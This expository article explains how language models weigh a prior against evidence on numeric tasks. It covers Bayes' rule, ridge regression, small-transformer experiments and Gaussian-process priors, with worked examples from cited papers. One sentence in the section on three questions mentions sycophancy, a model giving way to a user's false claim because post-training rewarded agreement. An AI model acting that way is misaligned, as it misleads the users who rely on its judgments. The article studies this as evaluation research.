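# Synthetic numeric tasks as probes of how language models combine prior knowledge and evidence

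## What it means for a model to weigh a prior against evidence

A language model learns from a very large body of text how passages tend to continue, and a passage can consist of numbers. Suppose a prompt lists three input-output pairs, 3 → 7, 5 → 11 and 8 → 17, and asks for the output for 10. Doubling the input and adding one fits all three pairs, so 21 is the natural answer. But the rule 2x + 1 + (x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 8)/10 also fits them, and it gives 28. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this problem is general. Many functions agree on every pair in a finite prompt but disagree about the next input, so the model's answer also depends on what it learned in training.

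Researchers call this kind of adjustment to a prompt *in-context learning*. The prompt changes the model's internal activity but not its parameters, the numbers set by training. The model's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible rules before it processes the examples, and the examples are the *evidence*. Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising beliefs, multiplies each possible rule's prior probability by its *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if that rule were true. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the *posterior*.

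In the example, both rules reproduce the pairs exactly, so they have the same likelihood. An observer who considers only these two rules, and starts at 95 per cent for the straight line and 5 per cent for the curve, therefore keeps those probabilities after seeing the pairs. The observer's *posterior prediction* is the average of the two rules' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities, or 0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 28 = 21.35.

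The words in a prompt can shift a model's prior even when the numbers stay the same. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, rows from 20 scientific datasets, once with the variable names and once without. They scored the predictions by R², where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. The names raised the median R² by 0.343 with five example rows, but by only 0.04 with 100. This is consistent with Bayesian updating, since a prior should matter less with more evidence. Taken alone, though, it is weak support, because with 100 rows the models scored well even without the names and had little error left to remove.

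### Bayes' rule as a sum and as an average

With two hypotheses, Bayes' rule reduces to addition. Take a coin that is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and an observer who gives the biased coin a probability of 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each head is 1.5 times as probable under the biased coin as under the fair one, and each tail is half as probable. These numbers are *likelihood ratios*. Seven heads and one tail multiply the odds by 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or about 8.5, which turns 1 to 4 into roughly 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68 per cent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

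posterior log odds = prior log odds + log likelihood ratio

In natural logarithms the coin gives −1.39 + 2.15 = 0.76.

On this scale, the same evidence moves every observer the same distance. The eight flips raise one observer's probability from 50 per cent to about 90 and another's from 1 per cent to about 8, but both observers move by 2.15. We can therefore describe how strongly a model responds to evidence without reference to its prior. A model that moved by half of 2.15 would have an *evidence weight* of 0.5.

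*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same sum to language models. It splits a model's log odds for a concept into a prior term and a likelihood term that changes with the number of examples. For an ideal observer, the likelihood term grows on average in proportion to the number of independent examples. The paper adds a discount that makes this term grow more slowly.

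Many numeric tasks ask for a quantity and not for a choice between two hypotheses. The simplest case is the one where both the prior and the measurement error follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its spread is the standard deviation, the square of that is the variance, and one over the variance is the *precision*. The ideal answer is then a weighted average:

prior weight = prior precision / (prior precision + measurement precision)

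posterior mean = prior weight × prior mean + (1 − prior weight) × measurement

A prior with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 has a precision of 0.01. If a measurement of 70 also has a standard deviation of 10, the two precisions are equal and the answer is 60, halfway between 50 and 70. If the measurement's standard deviation is 5, its precision is 0.04, the prior's weight falls to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the answer is 66.

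| Standard deviation of the measurement | Its precision | Prior weight | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.8 | 54 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 66 |

The precisions of independent measurements add, so four measurements that average 70, each with a standard deviation of 10, count as much as one measurement of 70 with a standard deviation of 5. Combined with the prior, either gives an estimate of 66. An evaluator can strengthen the evidence by making each measurement more reliable or by supplying more of them.

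The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the prior weight from a model's answer. If a model with a prior mean of 50 answers 62 after a measurement of 70, its prior weight is (70 − 62)/(70 − 50) = 0.4. This weight depends only on the ratio of the two precisions, so a single answer cannot show whether the model has a firm prior or treats the measurement as unreliable.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, fitted this weighted average to nine language models' estimates of lengths, positions, distances and durations. They call the formula with a fixed prior a static *Bayesian observer*, and they compared it with a non-probabilistic model in which the estimate is a straight-line function of the true value. When the prior and the noise stay constant, the Bayesian formula is also a straight line, so a simple habit of moving every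 answer towards the middle fits just as well. The two give different estimates only when the reliability of the evidence, and therefore the ideal weight, changes.

Another way to express the strength of a prior is as a number of imaginary observations. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) does this for coin flips with the Beta distribution, the standard prior for an unknown rate. If the prior has strength w₀, its share of the forecast after n flips is w₀/(w₀ + n). An observer who considers every rate equally probable has w₀ = 2, and after k heads in n flips forecasts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Seven heads in eight flips raise this observer's forecast from 50 to 80 per cent, but raise the forecast of an observer with w₀ = 100 from 50 to only about 53 per cent.

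### Priors from training and priors in the prompt

A language model's prior, the belief it starts with, can come from two places, and the difference matters for any experiment. A *pretrained prior* comes from training, and nobody wrote it down. A *stated prior* is a sentence in the prompt, such as "values of this kind average 50, with a standard deviation of 10".

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B complete sentences like "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 wordings, and measured the probability of heads. Every model was biased towards heads. They then told the models in the prompt that the coin landed on heads a given percentage of the time. Models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, still gave heads a probability of roughly 60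 to 80 per cent whatever the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mostly when the stated figure was 0 or 100 per cent. Showing actual flips worked better than describing the coin. In Llama 3.1 8B, as few as three flips markedly improved the estimate, although even 100 did not remove the error. These models were small and far behind current ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but an evaluator still cannot assume that a model uses a prior written into its prompt.

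A model that departs from the stated figure is not necessarily wrong, either. A stated prior is strictly a report, and *Same Answer, Different Future* points out that Bayes' rule does not determine how to respond to a report without a model of its source. Suppose an observer thinks the source is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative. If told that a coin lands heads with probability s, the observer should forecast heads with probability rs + (1 − r)/2. For a stated 90 per cent and a source that is right four times in five, the forecast is 82 per cent. If the observer already leans towards heads, its own probability of heads replaces the one half, and with r near zero the forecasts would then look much like those of Gupta and colleagues' untuned models.

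Researchers can also supply a prior through examples. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the prior behind ordinary in-context learning is unknown and that no one controls it. The paper instead trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on prompts that contain several complete datasets generated from one prior, followed by the dataset to predict. Replacing the opening datasets with ones generated from a different prior then changes the prior the model uses.

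### Where the Bayesian reading comes from

The idea that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, could read "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples. Their explanation begins with the training text. A document usually has some hidden theme or format, which they call a concept; a short biography, for instance, moves from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from what came before. A list of examples sets off the same inference, and the prediction is an average over concepts:

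p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the concept that the examples share.

Prompts, however, do not look like training text. In a real biography, "German" is rarely followed by another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples remove. The proof assumes that the training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and emit a symbol at each step, and that the language model has learned this mixture exactly. Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.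 It stayed flat when the training text contained only one concept, and in-context learning failed on prompts built from concepts outside the training set. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, although order would not matter to an observer who treated the examples as independent draws.

The theorem is about an idealised predictor, and Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, notes that it does not extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, also found evidence against the Bayesian reading. In some settings, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. The Bayesian reading is still a common working hypothesis. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language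 Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes it as a frequent view and lists Falck and colleagues as the dissent.

### Behaving like a Bayesian and computing Bayes' rule

A model can give the answers that Bayes' rule prescribes without carrying out the rule internally. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) restates a result that gives one reason to expect such answers. If training covers many tasks from one distribution, the predictions that minimise the usual training loss are exactly the posterior predictions. This result describes the best possible predictor of any design, and does not establish whether or how a particular network matches it. Zhao describes the outcome as *amortized* inference, in which the work of inference is done once, during training, and the network then maps prompts to answers approximately as Bayes'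 rule would, without consulting an explicit prior. Other procedures can produce the same mapping. For straight-line rules with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, for example, ridge regression, a standard statistical method that shrinks its estimates towards zero, gives the ideal prediction.

A current model can also recall the textbook formula and apply it in its written reasoning. This shows that the model knows statistics, but not how it weighs evidence when nothing in the prompt suggests a calculation. For this reason, Ma, Wang and Fountas switched off extended reasoning in every model where that was possible. Gupta and colleagues claim only that their models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way.

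Wu uses a small construction to show why the distinction has practical consequences. Two systems have the same prior about a hidden switch, receive the same evidence and report the same probability that the switch is on, so questions about probability alone cannot tell them apart. A second task requires them to reverse a binary input whenever the switch is on. One system uses its probability and succeeds, but the other always returns the input unchanged, so it is wrong whenever the switch is on.

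### Why the tasks use numbers

Most of what people ask a language model has no computable ideal answer. Gupta and colleagues criticize earlier work on question answering and text prediction because nobody knows the true posterior in those tasks, so nobody can measure how far a model is from it. For a coin or a Gaussian measurement, one line of arithmetic gives the posterior.

With numeric tasks, an evaluator can also make finely graded changes, such as cutting a standard deviation from 10 to 5 or raising the number of examples from five to 100, and calculate in advance how far the answer should move. That calculation isn't possible when the input is a paragraph of argument.

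The third advantage is protection against memorised answers. Published datasets may be part of the training text, which is why Ma, Chen and colleagues included six that appeared after the training cutoffs of all five models. Generating new numbers is a more direct solution, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist when its training ended. Models still bring expectations to new data, however. Gupta and colleagues invented the coin flips in their experiment, and the models were still biased towards heads.

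### Three questions to keep apart

A numeric result can bear on three different questions: whether the task isolates the influence of the prior, whether the model's updating is Bayesian, and whether the result predicts *alignment-relevant judgments*, those whose errors affect whether a model is honest and safe to rely on.

When the variable names and the examples point to the same relation, a good prediction could have come from either. Ma, Chen and colleagues criticize earlier studies on this ground. To measure how much each source contributes, a task has to hold one fixed while varying the other, or make the two conflict.

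A task can isolate the prior perfectly and still show that a model's updating is not Bayesian. For example, a model might always answer halfway between its prior mean and the measurement. Its prior weight would be easy to measure and always 0.5. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10, that weight is correct when the measurement's standard deviation is also 10, too low when it is 20, and too high when it is 5.

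Even flawless updating on numbers would not answer the last question. A numeric task can state a measurement's standard deviation, but when a user insists on a false claim, the model has to judge how reliable the user is without such a figure. Post-training, the stage that follows text prediction, may also have rewarded agreement for its own sake, so that a model gives way without any change in what it would otherwise treat as true, a failing known as sycophancy. As Wu's second system illustrates, a correct probability need not determine what a system does next. Testing whether numeric scores predict a model's judgments about users, known as their *predictive validity*, requires measuring both on the same models.

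## Checking the method on small models whose prior is known

An evaluator who estimates a commercial language model's prior has no known prior to check the estimate against. Experimenters can test the method on a small network trained from scratch on artificial problems. They write a program that draws a random rule, computes some examples from it and trains the network to predict the next output. An ideal predictor's prior would be the distribution they chose for drawing the rules. A method that recovers the wrong prior from such a network is unlikely to do better on a large one.

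In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a network in this way on linear rules with 20 inputs. Each rule multiplied each input by its own weight and added the results. The 20 weights were drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The network was a transformer with 9.5 million parameters and the same design as the language model GPT-2, but it was never trained on text. At each of 500,000 training steps, it predicted outputs for 64 new prompts, and the training procedure adjusted its parameters to reduce the squared error.

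Garg and colleagues then froze the network's parameters and tested it on new rules. The examples contained no noise, so 20 of them determine a rule's 20 weights, and least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, makes no error from then on. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The network could not have done this by recalling a similar rule from training, because even the closest of its 32 million training rules would give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 different rules did about as well on new ones.

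That last result makes the network's prior harder to identify. If the training data contain 10,000 rules, the prior is, strictly speaking, a list of those rules, and a predictor with that prior should fail on any rule not on the list. To find out which prior a network's answers reflect, an experimenter needs to know what each candidate prior would predict.

### Two reference predictors

Take the simplest case, y = wx + noise, with one unknown slope w. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and the slopes come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². Adding the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood gives, apart from a constant,

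log posterior(w) = −Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)² / 2σ² − w² / 2τ²

This is a quadratic in w, which makes the posterior Gaussian, with its mean at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + σ²/τ²)

This is ridge regression, and its pull towards zero comes from the term σ²/τ², which least squares lacks. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives the general version, which allows several inputs and a prior mean μ other than zero. For one slope it becomes

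w = (Σxᵢyᵢ + μσ²/τ²) / (Σxᵢ² + σ²/τ²)

Now suppose the slopes come from a finite list, each equally often. The posterior probability of a slope wⱼ on the list is proportional to exp(−Σ(yᵢ − wⱼxᵢ)² / 2σ²), and the best estimate is the average of the listed slopes, weighted by these probabilities. We call this the *finite-list predictor*.

For the points (1, 2.2) and (2, 3.8), with both variances equal to 1, Σxᵢyᵢ is 9.8 and Σxᵢ² is 5. Least squares gives a slope of 9.8/5 = 1.96 and ridge gives 9.8/6 = 1.63, so the prior has a weight of one sixth. For a learner whose list contains only the slopes 0.5 and 1, the squared errors add up to 10.73 and 4.68 respectively. The likelihood ratio in favour of a slope of 1 is exp(6.05/2), or about 20.6, so that slope has a probability of 95.4 per cent. The probability-weighted average slope is about 0.98. For an input of 3, ridge predicts 4.9 and the finite-list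 predictor predicts 2.9.

Repeating the same two measurements moves the estimates further apart:

| Times each point appears | Ridge slope | Finite-list slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 1.00 |

Both predictors apply Bayes' rule correctly. The finite-list predictor stays at 1 because its prior gives every slope near 2 a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

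### How many tasks a network needs

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with both formulas. Each task was a set of eight weights, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples with a noise variance of 0.25. Before training, they drew a fixed list of tasks from a Gaussian. Every training sequence used a task from this list, with new inputs and new noise. They varied the length of the list while always training on 128 million sequences in total, and tested the networks both on listed tasks and on new tasks from the same Gaussian.

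With up to about 64 tasks in the list, a network's error closely followed that of the finite-list predictor, so it was near the ideal on listed tasks and poor on new ones. With longer lists, the error moved towards that of ridge. The finite-list predictor eventually agrees with ridge too, because a long enough list of Gaussian draws resembles the Gaussian itself, so this shift alone would prove little. But the networks approached ridge with much shorter lists than the finite-list predictor needed, and they clearly outperformed that predictor on new tasks.

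Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences per task. As expected, this pushed the network's predictions towards its list when the list had between about 1,000 and 16,000 tasks. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and more sequences per task brought the predictions closer to ridge. With 32,768 tasks, the standard training run already included about 3,900 sequences per task.

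The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. It fell to between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a smaller transformer, and stayed there when training lasted four times as long. It rose only moderately with problem size, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with eight weights to 2¹⁶ with 32. To check whether the networks had simply stored their lists imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues blurred each listed task into a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed predictions from the blurred list.

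### Whether the result is Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues call this learning non-Bayesian in the sense that the network departs from the finite-list predictor, which applies Bayes' rule with the list of training tasks as the prior. The network does so even though matching that predictor would reduce the training error. They conclude that Bayesian inference on the pretraining distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning.

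But ridge is also the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, therefore describe both predictors as Bayesian, one with a prior over the listed tasks and the other with a prior over the distribution that produced the list. In regression and two other settings, they found that transformers shifted between the two predictors as the number of tasks and the amount of training changed. They also treat training as a choice between the predictors. The finite-list predictor starts at a disadvantage because it is more complex, and the disadvantage grows with the list, but training increasingly favors it because it fits the training data better. With three fitted parameters, this account predicts the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions not used for the fit.

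The disagreement is partly about the word "Bayesian", since both papers accept that networks trained on enough tasks behave like ridge regression. The reply is still substantive, because the experimenters fixed the Gaussian prior before training and the account makes predictions that could have failed. Otherwise it could be empty, since one can describe many predictors as Bayesian by choosing a suitable prior afterwards.

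*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives a more recent explanation of why networks generalise, one that doesn't involve a choice between predictors. Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression, a simpler method whose features stay fixed during training. They split the finite-list predictor into polynomial terms of increasing degree and found that the method learns the low-degree terms first. The terms up to degree three come close to ridge. On this account, a model that solves new tasks has not finished learning its list, and with more data it begins to memorise. The higher terms depend on how the listed tasks differ from a true Gaussian. When Turnbull and Simon removed those differences without changing the number of tasks, transformers took substantially longer to memorise. They conclude that how Gaussian the tasks are matters more than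 their number.

Other experiments also found that generalisation can be temporary. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), some regression networks first matched ridge and later settled between the two predictors. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. They found two thresholds in the number of training chains. The network memorises its chains below the lower threshold, and between the two it generalises for a while and then memorises. It appears to generalise indefinitely above the upper threshold, because it cannot reliably store that many chains. The same list of tasks can therefore produce different priors at different points in training, so an experimenter who wrote the list still has to check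 the network against both predictors.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

An experimenter can remove most of this ambiguity by drawing a new task for every training sequence. Agarwal and colleagues did this with tasks they call *Bayesian wind tunnels*, which have a posterior that can be calculated exactly and far too many possible rules to memorise. In one of them, a rule matches 20 inputs to 20 outputs, with no output used twice, and the prompt reveals the pairs one at a time. The ideal forecast gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, each with a probability of 25 per cent, and the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The entropy of the forecasts from a transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits on average. Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues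 also compared the full sets of probabilities, which agreed closely.

Their regression task had three weights, six examples and a noise variance of 0.25. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two forecasts are identical, was 0.034 for the transformer and 0.22 for a plain feed-forward network of the same size. The feed-forward network received the whole prompt at once but had no attention mechanism for relating one part to another. Both networks were trained on the same distribution, so a known prior does not guarantee that a network will use it well.

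Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, made the kind of rule uncertain too. With equal probability, a rule on the numbers 0 to 15 either added a constant, wrapping round after 15, or matched inputs to outputs at random. Two examples with the same shift favour the additive rule by 15 to 1, and three favour it by 210 to 1, which gives it a posterior probability of 99.5 per cent. A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the ideal entropy. When each prompt relabelled the numbers and included a key, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times as large did hardly better. Networks also failed, with an error of 1.11 bits, when the structured rule multiplied by one constant and added another, wrapping round after 16.

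These failures can mislead anyone who measures priors, because a network that cannot do the arithmetic connecting the examples to a rule will respond too little to them, and so can look as if it has a strong prior against the rule. The difficulty depends on the task. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer had to allow for two families of regression rule, one linear and one that first applies a smooth nonlinear function to the inputs. The gap between its predictions and the ideal mixture had almost vanished after three or four examples.

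### Two modes of inference in one network

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found that the same network can use its list on some prompts and generalise on others, although the experiments with fixed lists might suggest that a network does only one or the other. They trained small transformers on dice with unknown biases, on regression with six weights and on Markov chains. For each training task they computed a *task vector*, the average internal activity on long prompts from that task minus the average over all tasks.

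On prompts from familiar tasks, the activity was close to an average of task vectors, each weighted by approximately the posterior probability of its task. In the two-slope example, an ideal network of this kind would combine about 95 per cent of the vector for slope 1 with 5 per cent of the vector for slope 0.5. As examples accumulate, the average approaches a single vector.

A mixture of this kind can only describe tasks between the ones on the list. On unfamiliar tasks, the networks relied on statistics computed from the prompt, such as the ridge estimate, and represented them in directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors. These directions appeared only when training had included enough tasks. An evaluator would find the list when testing familiar rules but something broader when testing new ones, so such a network has no single prior.

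Yan and colleagues also show that the description fails on a task in which they scattered the brackets of a balanced string among random digits. No short summary of the earlier symbols is enough to predict the next bracket, and the task vectors did not work.

### Supplying the prior through earlier datasets

*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* tests whether one network can work with many priors. It replaces a hidden prior with 20 example datasets, each containing 50 examples, at the start of each prompt. In the basic regression test, every dataset has its own eight weights, drawn from Gaussians with variance 1 and a shared mean. The mean varies between prompts from −8 to 8, so the network has to infer it from the opening datasets.

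The paper compares the network with a hierarchical Bayesian calculation, which receives the same data and the correct form of the prior but also has to infer the mean. The two agreed closely regardless of how many examples of the final task the prompt contained. But when the true mean lay outside the training range and there were few of those examples, the network predicted better. The calculation assigns zero probability to means below −8 or above 8, so the network again did better on unfamiliar tasks by departing from the exact answer for its training distribution.

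This design allows a direct check on a measurement of prior weight. For the earlier points (1, 2.2) and (2, 3.8), the ideal estimate is 1.63 when the opening datasets have slopes centred on 0 with variance 1. If the slopes are centred on 3 instead, with the same variance, the estimate becomes (9.8 + 3)/6 = 2.13. Moving the prior mean by 3 therefore moves the estimate by 0.5, a ratio of one sixth, which is the prior weight calculated earlier. The measurement should also give one sixth when applied to a network that matches the ideal predictor.

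### What does not carry over to large language models

Nobody chose the distribution of tasks for a large language model. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are, so their diversity threshold has no known equivalent in language.

Dalal and colleagues tested five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the rules in the test were ordinary one-to-one matchings of the numbers 0 to 15, and the other half were matchings that undo themselves, so that if 3 gives 9, 9 gives 3. The models became more certain as they saw more examples, but the smallest average error in entropy among them was 0.55 bits, compared with about 0.01 for a small transformer trained on the task. Dalal and colleagues warn that the size of the gap is only indicative, because they had to estimate the commercial models'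 forecasts from the five most probable answers or from 20 samples.

A more basic problem is that the prompt told the models only that the rule was one-to-one. The small transformer had learned in training that half the rules undo themselves, but the commercial models could not know this. In one sequence from Dalal and colleagues, three examples favour a self-undoing rule by 17 to 1. An observer who initially gives such rules a 50 per cent probability should then reach 95 per cent, but one who starts at 1 per cent should reach only about 15 per cent. The test would count the second observer as badly wrong even though it had updated perfectly.

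Examining a large model's internal activity does not reveal its prior either. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, found that open language models, like the small networks, have a direction in their internal activity that corresponds to uncertainty. In Pythia-410M, removing that direction disrupted the internal pattern but did not proportionately damage the model's Bayesian-like behaviour. They do not claim that language models compute true posteriors for natural language. An evaluator therefore has to estimate a language model's prior from its answers before working out how far the model should move in response to evidence.

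## Recovering what a language model expects of an unnamed function

When a prompt contains only numbers, a language model has no names or units to guide it, so its answer depends on what it expects of functions in general. Suppose the prompt gives one example, an output of 1 for an input of 10, and asks for the output at 12. A model that expects smooth functions should answer close to 1, while one that expects outputs to vary sharply between nearby inputs should stay closer to what it would have guessed without the example.

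An evaluator can recover such a prior by comparing the model's answers with those of observers with known priors, or by repeatedly feeding the model's answers back as new evidence until the original evidence no longer affects them. Asking the model to describe its prior is easier, but the description may not match the prior it uses.

### Priors over functions

Statisticians describe expectations about functions with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. Choose any set of inputs, and the outputs there jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The *kernel* is a formula for how strongly two outputs vary together, given the distance between their inputs. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe it as a definition of similarity, since inputs that the kernel treats as close should have similar outputs. For a distance r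 and a variance of 1, two common kernels are

squared exponential: k(r) = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

Matérn 1/2: k(r) = exp(−r / ℓ)

The *length scale* ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs become nearly unrelated. The squared exponential is almost flat close to r = 0, so neighbouring outputs are nearly identical and the functions are very smooth. The Matérn 1/2 kernel drops steeply from r = 0, and its functions are continuous but too jagged to have a slope at any point.

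Let y be the list of observed outputs, K the table of kernel values between the observed inputs, k* the list of kernel values between those inputs and the new one, and σ² the variance of the noise. If the prior mean is zero, the prediction for the new output is a Gaussian with

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(0) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k* + σ²

With a single example, the mean reduces to k(r)y / (1 + σ²), a weighted average of the observed output and the prior mean of zero. In the example above, r is 2. With a length scale of 8 and a noise variance of 0.001, the smooth kernel predicts 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the rough kernel predicts 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.63. The prior's weight is 3 per cent with the smooth kernel and 22 per cent with the rough one.

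### Do the models learn the functions at all?

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026) drew 200 functions from each of four Gaussian processes, one for each pairing of the two kernels with a length scale of 1 or 8. They repeated this for functions of one, two, three and four inputs. They computed each function at 50 random points, with every input between 0 and 29, and added noise. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a "number predictor", listed between 0 and 49 examples and asked for the next output with no other text. The main tests used the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

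Akata and colleagues compared the models' errors with two baselines. The first was the error of Gaussian process regression on the same examples, which approximates the lowest achievable error. The second was the expected error of copying the output of the nearest input in the prompt, which requires no knowledge of the function. The Qwen-3 models generally approached the first baseline as examples accumulated and stayed well below the second. The 14-billion-parameter model was clearly better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion one did not improve significantly on the 14-billion one. They conclude that the models fit functions rather than simply recalling earlier numbers.

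However, copying is a weak baseline in this experiment. The functions and the noise both had a variance of 0.001. A copied output contains its own noise, which is unrelated to the noise in the correct answer, so the error from copying has a variance of at least 0.002, even if the neighbour has exactly the same input. Always answering zero also gives an error variance of 0.002, or an average error of about 0.036. An observer who knew the function perfectly would still have an average error of 0.025. A model could therefore beat copying by staying near the middle of the outputs, without learning the function's shape. The narrow range may also explain why errors hardly differed between functions of one input and functions of four, although 49 examples cover a four-dimensional space very thinly.

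Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion parameters ever beat copying, and only occasionally. Google's Gemma models did better, and the two Mistral models did very poorly.

Learning curves alone cannot reveal a model's prior. *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners* (Voudouris, Akata and Schulz, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which small Llama models, given up to 199 examples, made smaller errors on smoother functions. But smooth functions are easier for almost any learner, so this does not show that the models had a prior favoring them.

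### Which prior makes the answers most probable?

To look for the language model's prior, Akata and colleagues gave the examples from each prompt to Gaussian processes with different kernels. They then calculated the probability of the language model's answer under each process's prediction and averaged the logarithms of these probabilities. The kernel with the highest average is the best candidate for the language model's prior.

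For functions of one input, the answers of all three Qwen-3 models were most likely under the Matérn 1/2 kernel and least likely under the squared exponential, whichever kernel had generated the data. Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern. At face value, the models' priors favor rough functions, whereas people seem to expect smooth ones.

But the method failed a basic check. Akata and colleagues replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that used the squared exponential kernel, and tested it on functions drawn from that same kernel. Its predictions also scored much better under the rougher Matérn 1/2 kernel, so the method made a predictor with a smooth prior look as if it had a rough one. They attribute this to rough kernels making broader predictions, which penalise a miss less.

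For instance, suppose a model answers 1.6 in the earlier example. That is closer to the smooth kernel's prediction of 0.97 than to the rough kernel's 0.78. But it is 2.5 of the smooth kernel's standard deviations from the smooth prediction, and only 1.3 of the rough kernel's from the rough one. The log likelihood is therefore −2.7 under the smooth kernel and −1.3 under the rough one, so the analysis would count the answer as evidence for roughness by a factor of about four.

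Breadth probably doesn't fully explain this. On average, draws from a distribution score best under that same distribution, so the analysis should identify a Gaussian process correctly when it scores that process's answers under the same settings. This suggests that the predicting and scoring processes also differed in some other way, possibly in scale. Akata and colleagues drew functions with a variance of 0.001 but scored the answers under processes with a variance of 1.

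The mismatch in scale also casts doubt on Akata and colleagues' interpretation that the models expect smoother functions in higher dimensions, which rests on the answers being most likely under the smooth kernel when there were three or four inputs. With that many inputs, the examples are so sparse that they barely change the scoring process's prediction, which stays close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer of zero has a log likelihood of −0.92 under that Gaussian. With four inputs, the 14-billion model's answers had an average log likelihood of about −0.88 under the rough kernel and −0.74 under the smooth one. If the answers were all near zero, a predictive variance of about 0.9 for the rough kernel and 0.7 for the smooth one would produce this gap, regardless of what the model expected.

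### The correction and what survives it

Akata and colleagues tried to correct for breadth by treating each answer as a noisy version of the kernel's prediction. They added an extra variance τ² to every prediction and chose the single value that best fitted the misses under all the kernels together. This makes the widths more alike, so closeness to the predicted mean counts for more. In the example, with a τ² of 0.5, the answer 1.6 has a log likelihood of −0.99 under the smooth kernel and −1.24 under the rough one, so the comparison now favors the smooth kernel instead of the rough one.

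The same reversal happened in the real data. After the correction, the models' answers were sometimes more likely under smoother kernels, depending on the functions in the prompt. The claim that language models expect functions as jagged as those from a Matérn 1/2 kernel therefore does not hold.

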